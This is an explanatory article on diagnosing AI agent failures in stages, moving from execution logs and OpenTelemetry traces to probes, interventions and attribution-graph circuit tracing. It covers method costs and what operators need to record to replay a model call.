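# Tracing AI agent behaviour in stages, from execution logs to circuits inside a single model call

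## Agent episodes, model calls and two ways of examining them

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task by repeatedly having a large language model (a program that generates text) choose an action and then giving it the result. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and operate websites. When an agent does something wrong or strange, the people who run it can look for the reason in the record of the task, which shows what went into the model and what came out. If they have access to the model's internal computations, they can also examine how it produced that output.

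Execution logs are quick to search, even when a task took thousands of model calls. Analysing what happens inside the model is slow, and the most detailed method, circuit tracing, takes considerable effort to explain one word or word fragment of one output. Tracing agent behaviour in stages therefore means searching the logs for the few moments that matter, then using internal analysis only on those.

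### One search for a used car

In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a model and a harness. The harness is ordinary code that assembles the text the model receives, carries out any action specified in the model's output, and includes the result in the next text. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, this cycle repeats in the company's own agents until the model produces a response that calls for no further action.

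A call is one run of the model on one input, producing one output. A tool run is the harness carrying out the action requested in a call, and an observation is whatever the tool run returns. A step is a call with its tool run and observation. An episode is everything the system does on one task, in order.

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied agents on live websites. One task was "Find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on CarMax" (CarMax is an American used-car dealer). At every step, their harness gives the model a simplified description of the current page and a list of available actions, and instructs it to choose from the list. On this task, the model output an action to type "Tesla Model 3" into a box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword", which was not on the list. A valid choice would have been to click "Shop" in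 the page header, which opens the stock of cars.

That action is real, and it is step 2 in the table. The other four steps are fictional and complete the episode.

| Call | Output of the call | Tool run | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Close the notice covering the home page | The harness clicks "Close" | Home page; the list includes "Shop" and "Tesla buying guide" |
| 2 | Type "Tesla Model 3" into the search box | The harness looks for the box and finds none | An error message and the same home page |
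| 3 | Click "Tesla buying guide" | The harness clicks the link | An article about used Teslas |
| 4 | Scroll down | The harness scrolls | A photograph of a 2021 Model 3, with a price |
| 5 | Final answer: a 2022 Model 3 is on sale at that price | None | None |

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so anything it uses from earlier calls must be in the new prompt. Van Duijn and colleagues write the model as a function, f(p) → a, from a prompt p to an answer a. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, developers must by default send the full conversation history with each request, although a newer option, still in beta, lets the company's servers hold the conversation for a short time.

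Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, give the notation. At time t the agent has the history

H_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …, o_t),

where each o is an observation (o_0 is the opening input) and each a is an action. The model, with its trained weights θ, produces the next action from that history: a_t = π_θ(· | H_t). Counting starts at zero, so the third call in the table works from H_2. That history holds the task with the opening page, the click on "Close", the home page, the attempt to type into the missing box, and the error message. Step 2 is over by then, but its text is part of what call 3 receives.

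Harnesses often trim the history. In each call, Aghzal and colleagues' harness repeats the task, adds at most the last three steps (each with a one-sentence thought, the action and a verdict on it) and then gives the current page. Call 5 therefore receives steps 2 to 4 but not step 1.

In this arrangement, step 2 can affect step 5 only through text that the harness carries forward or through a change on the website. An analyst who has the model and the exact input to call 5 can therefore rerun that call without replaying the rest of the episode.

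### What the records can settle

A transcript is the text record of an episode, including the model's written reasoning if it was saved. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms for it. Engineers who monitor large software systems use "trace" more narrowly. In OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for such monitoring, a span is the log entry for one operation. It has a name, a start and end time, a status, a set of attributes and the identifier of its parent span. A trace is a set of related spans, linked from parent to child. The car search would give a trace of ten spans: one for the whole episode and, beneath it, five for the model calls and four for the tool runs. The span for the second tool run would have an error status.

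An engineer can see from these records that the list of actions included "Shop" but not the search box the agent made up, so the harness had supplied the right information. The tool run failed and changed nothing on the site. The agent then left the home page and never came back to "Shop". A few lines of code can also find all other cases of this mistake by comparing every action in every episode with the list offered at that step.

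But some mistakes don't produce an error. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues), an earlier version of the CarMax study, separates surface-level failures from trajectory-level ones. A surface-level failure is visible in the output, as when the agent leaves a closing bracket off an otherwise correct command. In a trajectory-level failure, each output may be well formed, but the agent set out to do the wrong thing. In the paper's example, an agent has to fetch a footballer's statistics from espn.com but goes to Wikipedia instead. Clicking the buying guide in step 3 is also a trajectory-level failure. The link was on the list and the click worked, but the agent chose the wrong link.

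Records also include what the agent wrote, which can differ from what happened. Anthropic's guide distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, the final state of the environment. A booking agent may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome depends on whether the database contains a reservation. The final answer in the car search could also be wrong, and only checking CarMax's stock would show whether it is.

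The records cannot establish why the model produced a search box. Suppose it wrote "I will search for the car" just before the action. That sentence may not explain the action, because it is another output of the same call. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) cautions that written reasoning is self-reported and can diverge from the actual causes of behaviour. It recommends comparing each stated intention with the action and the tool result that followed. Sometimes there is no reasoning to compare. For example, Anthropic's interface returns the text of the model's thinking empty unless the developer asks for a summary.

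### What measurement inside a call can settle

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes a list of numbers, or vector, called an activation. The model in the CarMax study, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, has 28 layers, so an input of 5,000 tokens produces 140,000 activations at the layer outputs alone, each a few thousand numbers long. Nobody can read these directly, so the tools below extract something intelligible from them.

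A feature is a direction in the space of activations that represents a recognisable concept. An activation that points strongly along the direction for "search box" is evidence that the concept was active at that token. A probe is a small classifier, trained on activations, that detects one property. To build a probe that detects when the model chooses a made-up page element, a researcher collects activations from many calls and labels each call by whether the chosen element was on the list. The researcher then fits weights w and a constant b so that the score w·x + b is high for activations x from calls where the element was not on the list, and low for the others. The probe can then score a new call from its activation alone.

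Like all detectors, probes make mistakes, and two numbers, recall and precision, describe them. Recall is the share of relevant items that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are relevant. Suppose 50 calls in 1,000 contain a made-up element, and a probe flags 80 calls, 40 of them correctly. Its recall is 40 out of 50, or 80 per cent, and its precision is 40 out of 80, or 50 per cent. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall but lowers precision, because the probe also flags more calls that contain no made-up element.

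A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a property, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers need an intervention, which means changing something inside the model or its input and observing how the output changes. They can intervene on the input by deleting a sentence from the prompt and running the call again. Inside the model, one method is steering, which adds a multiple of some direction to the activations. Another is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. If the copied activation makes the model click "Shop" when it would otherwise have typed into the missing box, then that activation carries something the choice depends on.

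A circuit is a set of internal components and connections that together produce a behaviour. Circuit tracing, the more resource-intensive method, looks for one by building an attribution graph, which maps how strongly features influence each other and one output token on a single prompt. An analyst studying an agent therefore has to choose which token to trace. The output of call 2 includes the command to type, the description of the box and the text to enter, and only the description is wrong. The analyst would pick the token where the description begins, "Search", and ask what made it likely.

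Researchers could use these tools to investigate what the transcript leaves open about call 2. A probe could test whether the activations at the end of the input, before the model had written anything, already resembled those that precede made-up elements. Interventions could test whether the choice depended on the action list or on the wording of the task. None of this would show whether the search box contributed to the wrong final answer, because the website, the error message and the three later calls are outside the computation under study. Internal analysis also requires the model's weights, which customers of most commercial models do not have.

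### Four questions in order

Combining the two kinds of evidence is harder than collecting them. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, describe an error at time t that narrows the agent's reasoning at t+2, influences its choice of tool at t+4 and produces a visible failure only at t+7. An accurate explanation of the action at t+7 may still miss the reason for the failure. They add that execution logs and measurements of a model's attention have no common unit, so an analyst cannot directly compare them to find which part contributed most to the failure.

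The staged search does not use a common unit. The analyst uses each kind of evidence to answer a different question, then decides from the answer where to apply the next tool.

1. Which episodes deserve a closer look? An operator may have 100,000 transcripts and time to study fifty. Choosing by cheap means what gets the expensive analysis is triage. A check of actions against action lists would pick out the car search at once.
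2. Which step decided the result? The decisive step is the one held responsible for an episode's outcome, and researchers define it in different ways. In the car search there is a case for step 2, where the agent invented the box, for step 3, where it passed over "Shop" a second time, and for step 5, where it reported a 2021 car as a 2022 one. One way to decide is resampling, which means rerunning the model from a chosen point many times to see how often the outcome changes.
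3. Which passage of that call's input drove the output? For call 2 the candidates include the task sentence, the action list and the record of step 1. Qian and colleagues narrow the input twice, first to one component of the history (a tool result, say, or a retrieved memory) and then to sentences within it.
4. Which internal computation turned that passage into that output? Here probes, interventions on activations and attribution graphs come in.

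Finding which part of the input influenced a model's output is different from finding how the model computed that output. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a university course page, pairs input attribution with the question "Which inputs matter?" and circuits with "Which components compute the output?" An analyst could be certain that the action list drove the choice in call 2 without knowing how the model used the list to make that choice.

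Aghzal and colleagues also argue that explaining agents requires several levels of attribution that combine behavioural and internal analysis. Researchers have so far tested the stages mostly one at a time, and few published studies run all four on the same episodes. Later stages also cannot recover an episode that triage passed over. Zhu and colleagues raise a more basic doubt, arguing that some failures emerge from the interaction of an agent's parts and cannot be explained by examining each part separately. For such a failure, the search would still end at some call, but explaining that call would account for only part of the failure at best.

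### Why it failed and why it did that

Qian and colleagues distinguish failure attribution from agentic attribution. Failure attribution means finding the faulty step in an episode that went wrong, while agentic attribution means finding what drove any given action, whatever the result.

Their example is a customer-service agent that issues a refund when a customer asks for news of a delayed parcel. The refund is unreasonable, but a search for failures finds nothing because no tool returns an error and the customer may well be pleased. In their account, the agent's stored memory contained earlier refunds that had earned high scores, and these influenced the agent more than the customer's request did.

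Likewise, if the photograph in the buying guide had happened to show a 2022 Model 3 that was for sale, the car search would have produced the right answer and the invented search box would have gone unnoticed. An agent can also fail after making only sensible choices, for example because a website is under maintenance, in which case the cause lies outside the model. A failing grade may itself be wrong. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better.

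Which of the two questions an operator asks therefore determines what triage should look for. An operator who wants to repair failures can start with the failed episodes, but one who wants to know whether an agent acts for acceptable reasons has to include some successful episodes, which have no error message to search for.

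## How an attribution graph is built and what it costs

Circuit tracing is the slowest tool in the staged search, so the time it takes determines how far the earlier stages have to narrow the search. Researchers at Anthropic published the method in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure and tests it, mostly on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. One of the prompts in the second paper is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The researchers wanted to know whether the model gets there by way of Texas or has memorised the answer.

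### Replacing part of the model

Each layer of a language model has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a table of weights called the attention pattern sets how much each token receives from each earlier token. The MLP processes each token separately through a large number of units called neurons. Both parts add their results to the residual stream, a running vector for each token that passes through the layers. A typical neuron responds to many unrelated things, so neurons are poor units of explanation.

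A transcoder is a separate network that researchers train to imitate an MLP. It receives the same input and has to produce the same output, but it does so through a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used transcoders for circuit analysis in 2024. Anthropic's version is a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The activations of the features at layer ℓ are

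a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ),

where x_ℓ is the residual stream, E_ℓ is a matrix of learned weights (the encoder) and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ adds up contributions from that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ a_1 + D_2→ℓ a_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ.

Each D is a learned decoder matrix. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ_ℓ and the real MLP output, and a penalty keeps most features inactive. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

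Features in a cross-layer transcoder can write to several layers, which shortens the paths through the graph. A concept that persists through ten layers can appear as one feature instead of ten nearly identical ones. On one analogy prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

Ameisen and colleagues then replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model with the transcoder. This replacement model gave the same most likely next token as the original on only half of their test prompts, so they correct it for each prompt they study. At every token and layer, they add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's estimate. They also fix the attention patterns, and the scaling factors used to normalise the model's vectors, at their values from the original model's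 run on that prompt. The resulting local replacement model matches the original's output exactly on that prompt, although it may reach that output by a different route.

### From edges to a tested explanation

An attribution graph has four types of node: active features (each at a particular token), input tokens, error terms and candidate output tokens. Because attention and normalisation are now constant, one feature's direct effect on another is linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

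A(s→t) = a_s × Σ_ℓ d_s(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ) e_t.

Here a_s is the source's activation, d_s(ℓ) is the vector it writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the vector with which the target reads its input. J(ℓ) is the linear map that carries a vector from the source's token at layer ℓ to the target's token and layer, through the frozen attention and the residual stream. The sum runs from the source's layer to the layer before the target's.

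Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the input of a "say Austin" feature. The edge from "Texas" to "say Austin" then has a weight of 2. If a feature for another city contributes −0.6 and nothing else contributes, the input to "say Austin" is 1.4, and "say Austin" is active if that exceeds its threshold. The edges into a feature always add up to its input.

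The software finds all the edges into one target by running a backward pass, which works backward through the model to calculate how sensitive the target is to everything before it. It runs one backward pass for each active feature, so the computation needed for a graph grows in proportion to the number of active features.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. With these numbers in a matrix A, the influence of one node on another through paths of any length is

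B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. They keep the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the total influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98 per cent of what remains. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and all but one edge in 500. On one acronym prompt, a threshold of 95 per cent left 236 nodes and the default of 80 per cent left 55.

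A researcher then reads samples of text that activate each remaining feature, labels the feature, and merges nodes with the same role into a supernode. In the Dallas graph, a "Dallas" supernode feeds "Texas" and a "capital" supernode feeds "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" both lead to "say Austin". The graph also has direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin", so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route.

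The attribution graph describes the replacement model, and only an intervention on the original model can show whether the same thing happens in it. When Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features in Haiku, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", which is strong evidence for the two-step route.

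Some of these tests are weaker than they look. Ameisen and colleagues point out that, with attention held constant, the direct effect of one feature on the next matches the prediction almost by construction, so the informative results are the indirect effects further downstream and the change in the output. Over 20 prompts, they found a correlation of 0.72 between the influence the graph predicted and the effect of switching a feature off. When they perturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way, the two responded similarly one layer later but diverged over the following layers.

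### What frozen attention and error terms hide

A graph built with frozen attention shows what information moved between tokens, but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier word "Sally" but omits that attention went to that word because "Aunt" came before it.

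A multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended raised the same problem. The graph led back to a feature on the correct option but didn't show how the model had identified that option as correct. An agent that picks an action from a list faces a similar task, so a graph for the invented search box in the CarMax search could miss how the model used, or failed to use, the list in its prompt.

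Error terms hide parts of the computation in a different way. They feed into other nodes, but nothing feeds into them and nobody can interpret them. Ameisen and colleagues could not trace Haiku's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled capital letters back to its origin, because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. In a 2025 review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that error terms often block the important circuits.

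The graphs also contain only active features, so they do not show why the model did not do something else. To find out why an agent did not click "Shop", an analyst has to guess which inactive features matter and add them to the graph, or compare the prompt with a similar one on which the agent did click it.

A more basic worry is that the transcoder may reach the model's answer through different steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a per-layer transcoder showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, while the cross-layer version showed only a single early step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests for this problem on a toy model whose true circuit is known. The cross-layer transcoder rewrote a computation of several steps as a sum of one-step computations, and the usual penalty on active features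 encouraged this. The evidence from real language models is still preliminary. The flaw matters because people most want a graph to show whether the model used an intermediate step, as in the Dallas example.

### Costs and success rate in 2025

Researchers first have to train a transcoder for each model they study. Most of its weights are in the decoders, because each layer's features need a separate decoder for their own layer and every later one. A model with L layers needs L(L+1)/2 decoders, so the number grows roughly with the square of the depth. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers and roughly a billion parameters. The transcoder has 65,536 features per layer, and the model's vectors have 2,048 numbers, which works out at about 2 billion encoder weights and 18 billion decoder weights. A model twice as deep, with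 the same width and number of features per layer, would need almost four times as many decoder weights.

Ameisen and colleagues estimated the computing time at 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. For the 9-billion-parameter version, with more features and more training text, they estimated 3,844 hours. Storage was also a problem, since saving the activations of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on a billion tokens takes more than 130 terabytes, according to Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues.

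A graph grows with the length of the prompt, at roughly 100 active features per token. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the common practice of computing edges only for the 7,500 most influential features, because larger graphs do not fit well in memory.

A person then has to read the graph, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues report that, when the method works, a trained reader can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes. The overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours, and interventions take more time. The method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. For safety audits, they warn of "a very significant likelihood" that the method would miss the computation that matters.

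### Tracing everything in an episode of 200 calls

If an agent makes 200 calls, each call adds 2,000 tokens, and the harness keeps the whole history, the first call processes 2,000 tokens and the last processes 400,000. All 200 calls together process 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200), or about 40 million tokens. If 500 of each call's 2,000 new tokens are the model's own output and the rest are observations, the episode has 100,000 output tokens, each of which needs its own graph.

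The table compares a complete graph for a short prompt with one for the last call, at 100 active features per token. It counts each backward pass as processing the whole context once.

| | Prompt of 40 tokens | Context of 400,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Active features | 4,000 | 40 million |
| Possible edges between them | 8 million | 800 trillion |
| Tokens processed to compute them | 160,000 | 16 trillion |

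The context is 10,000 times longer, but the work is 100 million times greater because there are more features to trace back from and each backward pass covers more text. An analyst could reuse some of this work between calls, since each call repeats the earlier history and a model's activations at a token depend only on the text up to that point. That would avoid rebuilding the same early part of the graph 200 times, but the context would still be 400,000 tokens long.

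Limiting the graph to 7,500 features greatly reduces the processing, but not enough. Tracing one output token in the last call would still take 7,500 passes over 400,000 tokens, or 3 billion tokens of processing, about 75 times what the agent needed for the whole episode. Tracing all 100,000 output tokens would take nearly 4 million times as much processing as the episode. It is also unclear whether 7,500 features out of 40 million would be enough to explain anything. In 2025 Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues listed as an open question whether attribution graphs can work on contexts of thousands or hundreds of thousands of tokens.

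Reading 100,000 graphs would be just as impractical. At one to two hours each, it would take one person 50 to 100 working years, and even at ten minutes each it would take more than eight. At the 2025 success rate, about three-quarters of the graphs would give no satisfying explanation.

One person would need five to ten hours to read the attribution graphs for five well-chosen tokens, and one or two of the graphs might yield an explanation. This estimate assumes that the analyst can first shorten the context to a manageable length without changing what the model does.

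### Which costs have fallen by late 2026

Getting started became much easier in May 2025, when Anthropic released an open-source library for the method, with a website, Neuronpedia, where anyone can generate graphs for several open models. According to PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, the library computes the graph, displays it and lets the user test it by setting features to chosen values. Users had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by the time of the 2025 review. They don't have to train transcoders for these models, but the models are small, with between 1 and 4 billion parameters.

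Training has also become more accessible. Draye, Palit and colleagues released their code in March 2026. Their run on Llama-3.2-1B took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 processor-hours, and compression cut the stored activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4. The run used 300 million tokens of text, fewer than either of Ameisen and colleagues' estimates assumed, so it is unclear how much of the saving comes from better software. The number of decoders still grows with the square of the number of layers, and Draye, Palit and colleagues still describe cross-layer transcoders as expensive to train and analyse. A few months earlier, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, had called it "computationally prohibitive" to train one for OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

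Building graphs from the model's own neurons avoids training transcoders. In Ameisen and colleagues' comparison, neurons did worse than either type of transcoder, but they still expected neuron graphs to be useful. The title of *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) makes a stronger case for them. If a small set of neurons is enough to account for a behaviour, an analyst can trace it in a model that has no trained transcoder, and the graph has no transcoder reconstruction errors.

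Researchers have also started to explain the attention patterns that attribution graphs freeze. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains these patterns through interactions between features and adds the results to attribution graphs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) looks for the features that make a model attend to a particular token. Its method breaks the space in which a model matches tokens with one another into a few interpretable components. Neither approach has become standard. The code that Draye, Palit and colleagues released in 2026 still freezes attention, and they list attention attribution as future work.

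Explaining attention takes a lot of computation because dozens of attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention) can contribute to one edge. Draye, Lei and colleagues reduced the number of heads involved by training the model further with a penalty on every connection between tokens, while holding its prediction error close to the original level. Afterwards, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, had 0.22 per cent of its attention connections left, and OLMo-7B had 0.44 per cent. In GPT-2, the time needed to attribute attention for one graph fell from several hours to several minutes. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads accounted for most of the link between "large" and "small", compared with more than forty in the original model.

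The sparse model differs from the model that ran the episode. To use it to investigate an incident, an operator would have to deploy it from the start or check that it makes the same mistake on the same input.

The effort needed to read a graph has probably fallen most. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) give a language model descriptions of the features and have it sort the features into supernodes. By automated measures, these groups were as interpretable as those made by people. On 100 prompts like the Dallas one, the method found a supernode for the intermediate step in 97. They also had the system annotate 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia text, and a second model picked out those worth a person's time.

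Other researchers have automated related steps. *ADAG* (2026) generates descriptions of supernodes from the input tokens that drive them and the outputs they promote. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features into supernodes using fixed rules instead of a model. It then tests each supernode with interventions, comparing it with a random set of the same number of features from the same layers.

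The figure of 97 in 100 does not replace the 2025 success rate of one in four, because Patel and colleagues knew in advance which intermediate step to look for, whereas an analyst investigating an agent's mistake usually does not. Automated grouping also cannot recover what frozen attention or error terms leave out of the graph.

Length remains the hardest problem. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) proposes shrinking the graph by using features that summarise a whole turn of a conversation instead of a single token. For a hypothetical conversation of ten turns and 250 tokens in total, traced across four layers, this cuts the number of candidate nodes from about 128,000 to about 5,000. The reduction factor equals the average number of tokens in a turn, so it would be 2,000 if each turn were an agent step of 2,000 tokens. However, the graph can then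 show which step was involved but not which words within it.

An analysis that needs less computation can also help to decide which parts of the model to examine. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) treat each head's attention pattern as an image and train a vision model to recognise recurring shapes, which took less than 100 processor-hours. From the patterns alone, they could predict whether a code-writing model's completion would be correct, with an accuracy of 55 to 70 per cent depending on the task. Switching off a few of the heads this analysis singled out raised the model's accuracy by up to 13.6 per cent, but switching off too many made it collapse. They suggest using the analysis's ranking of heads to choose which ones to study in more detail. They trained the vision model on code excerpts cut to exactly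 256 tokens, so it is unknown whether the ranking would hold up on an agent's much longer context.

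## Recording an episode so that one call can be reopened

Operators have to decide what to record before they know which call will matter. To look inside the model during a call, an analyst has to run it again on exactly the same input. Most logging software is built to find slow or failing operations, and its logs often lack some of the information needed for that rerun.

### How tracing works

Tracing software opens a span when the agent starts an operation and closes it when the operation ends. The span's parent is whichever span was already open when it started. Each span records its own identifier, its parent's and the trace's, so a viewer can rebuild the tree.

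OpenTelemetry publishes conventions for naming these spans and their fields. Under its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, the name of the span for an agent's run begins with "invoke_agent". Under its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the span for a model call is usually named "chat" followed by the model's name. The span for a tool run is named "execute_tool" followed by the tool's name. The table shows the start of the CarMax search in this form, with invented identifiers and token counts.

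| Span | Identifier | Parent | Some recorded details |
|---|---|---|---|
| invoke_agent car-finder | a1 | none | Start and end of the episode |
| chat Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | b1 | a1 | 1,900 tokens in, 45 out |
| execute_tool click | c1 | a1 | No error |
| chat Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | b2 | a1 | 2,100 tokens in, 60 out |
| execute_tool type | c2 | a1 | Error: element not found |

Tools often run on another machine, where the software has no record of which span is open. The agent's process therefore sends the trace and span identifiers with its request, and the tool's process attaches its own spans to them. *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, an article from the database company Greptime, explains that without this step in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, the agent and the tool's server produce separate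 traces with nothing to link them.

The conventions require a model-call span to name the operation and the provider. They recommend including the model that answered, the temperature and other sampling settings, the reason the model stopped, and the number of input and output tokens. The text of the prompt and response is optional because it may contain personal data. According to Greptime, an operator can leave the text out (the default), record it on the span, or store it separately and link to it from the span. With the default settings, a trace of the car search would show that the second tool run failed but not which actions were on the list, so nobody could tell from it that the agent had made up the search box.

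Both documents have the status "Development", as do almost all the fields they define for AI systems, so the names may still change. OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* directs readers to a separate repository for the current text. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the text moved there in June 2026 and that on 21 August the repository still had the "Development" label and no official release. Version 1.37 of the conventions renamed the provider field from "gen_ai.system" to "gen_ai.provider.name", but software written for earlier versions keeps the old name by default, so a search through logs from a long period may have to check both.

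Someone also has to add the spans to each agent framework. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that this takes substantial engineering time. The project is testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of the work, with engineers reviewing the result.

### What a later analysis needs

To reopen a call, an analyst feeds the recorded input, followed by the recorded output, back into the same model and reads its activations. This gives the activations for both, including those just before the model began to describe the search box, without the model having to generate its answer again. To find out how often the model would have chosen differently, the analyst has to generate new outputs, which requires more of the record.

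The exact token sequence is the most important thing to record, because a missing instruction at the top of the prompt changes the activations at every later token. Even a log with full text may not be enough to rebuild the sequence. OpenTelemetry's fields hold messages, which the harness or the provider's server joins into one sequence, adding markers and tool definitions. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, logging software should not record tool definitions by default, because they can be large, and it is allowed to cut messages short.

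Some of the text may never have reached the operator. A provider can add its own instructions, and the model's reasoning is often hidden, as with Anthropic's interface. In long episodes, many harnesses also compact the history by replacing old steps with a summary. If the log has only the full transcript, an analyst can't tell what call 150 received. Rebuilding the input from all the earlier messages would include text the model never received and omit the summary it did receive.

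The token count on the span gives a quick check of the rebuilt input. If the rebuilt input has 4,850 tokens and the span shows 5,000, something is probably missing. A matching count doesn't prove that the text is right. The counts can also differ when nothing is missing, since the span may show billable tokens rather than used tokens. Greptime notes that logging software should report the billable count where a provider gives both.

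The analyst also needs the version of the model that answered the original call. An operator may request "gpt-4o" and get an answer from "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", which is why the conventions have separate fields for the two names. Running the call on a later version would produce activations from a different model, and a probe trained on one version may not work on the other. If the developer has deleted the old weights, nobody can recompute the original activations.

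Sampling settings affect how likely the recorded output was. A model gives each token i a score z_i, and the sampler picks that token with a probability proportional to exp(z_i / T), where T is the temperature. Suppose only "Shop" and "Search" are plausible, and at T = 1 the sampler picks "Shop" four times out of five. At T = 0.5 the odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1, so the chance of "Search" falls from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent. An analyst who has the scores but not the temperature can't tell whether the mistake was common or rare.

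The random draws matter when someone changes one step and wants the rest of the episode to use the same draws as before. A seed, the number that starts a random generator, is not enough if the generator advances with each token. If call 2 used 60 random numbers in the original run and 65 in the altered one, call 3 starts from a different place in the sequence. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, proposes deriving the randomness for each step from a key that depends only on the episode, the step number and the repetition number. Call 3 then gets the same draws whatever happened in call 2.

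The record has to contain tool outputs exactly as the model received them. CarMax's stock changes, so opening the same page a week later gives a different observation. The harness in the car search also simplified each page before passing it to the model, so a saved copy of the web page would be enough only if the analyst had the code that simplified it. Running a tool again can also do harm, for example by booking a second flight.

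### Storing activations or recomputing them

OpenTelemetry's model-call span has no field for activations, and their size makes it impractical to save all of them. In a model with 80 layers, where each activation has 8,192 numbers and each number takes two bytes, the activations for one token occupy 80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 megabytes. A million tokens take about 1.3 terabytes.

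The episode of 200 calls in the previous section ended with a context of 400,000 tokens. If the harness only appends text to the context, an operator would have to save each token's activations only once. The table compares what the operator could keep.

| What the operator saves | Size for the episode |
|---|---|
| Token numbers only, at 4 bytes each | 1.6 MB |
| One probe's score at every token | 0.8 MB |
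| All layers, at the last input token of each call | 262 MB |
| One layer, at every token | 6.6 GB |
| All layers, at every token | 524 GB |

A harness that rewrites the history removes the saving. In the worst case every call needs its own set of activations, about 52 terabytes for the 40 million tokens processed in this episode.

Recomputing needs only the token IDs, the weights and some processing time. If the harness only appended text, one pass over the final context of 400,000 tokens gives the activations for the whole episode. Recomputing also lets an analyst read the attention patterns and intervene inside the model, which saved activations don't allow without the weights.

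For most operators, it makes sense to save the tokens and recompute the activations. Saving activations is worth the space for a few calls when the weights may not be available later. If a probe has to run during the episode anyway, its scores are worth saving because they take up almost no room. A small sample of saved activations also helps confirm that a later recomputation used the right model and input.

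### Why a replay may differ from the original

Rerunning a model call often gives a different output, even at temperature zero, where the sampler always takes the token with the highest score. Mahale reports that in 2025 Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions, which first diverged at the 103rd token.

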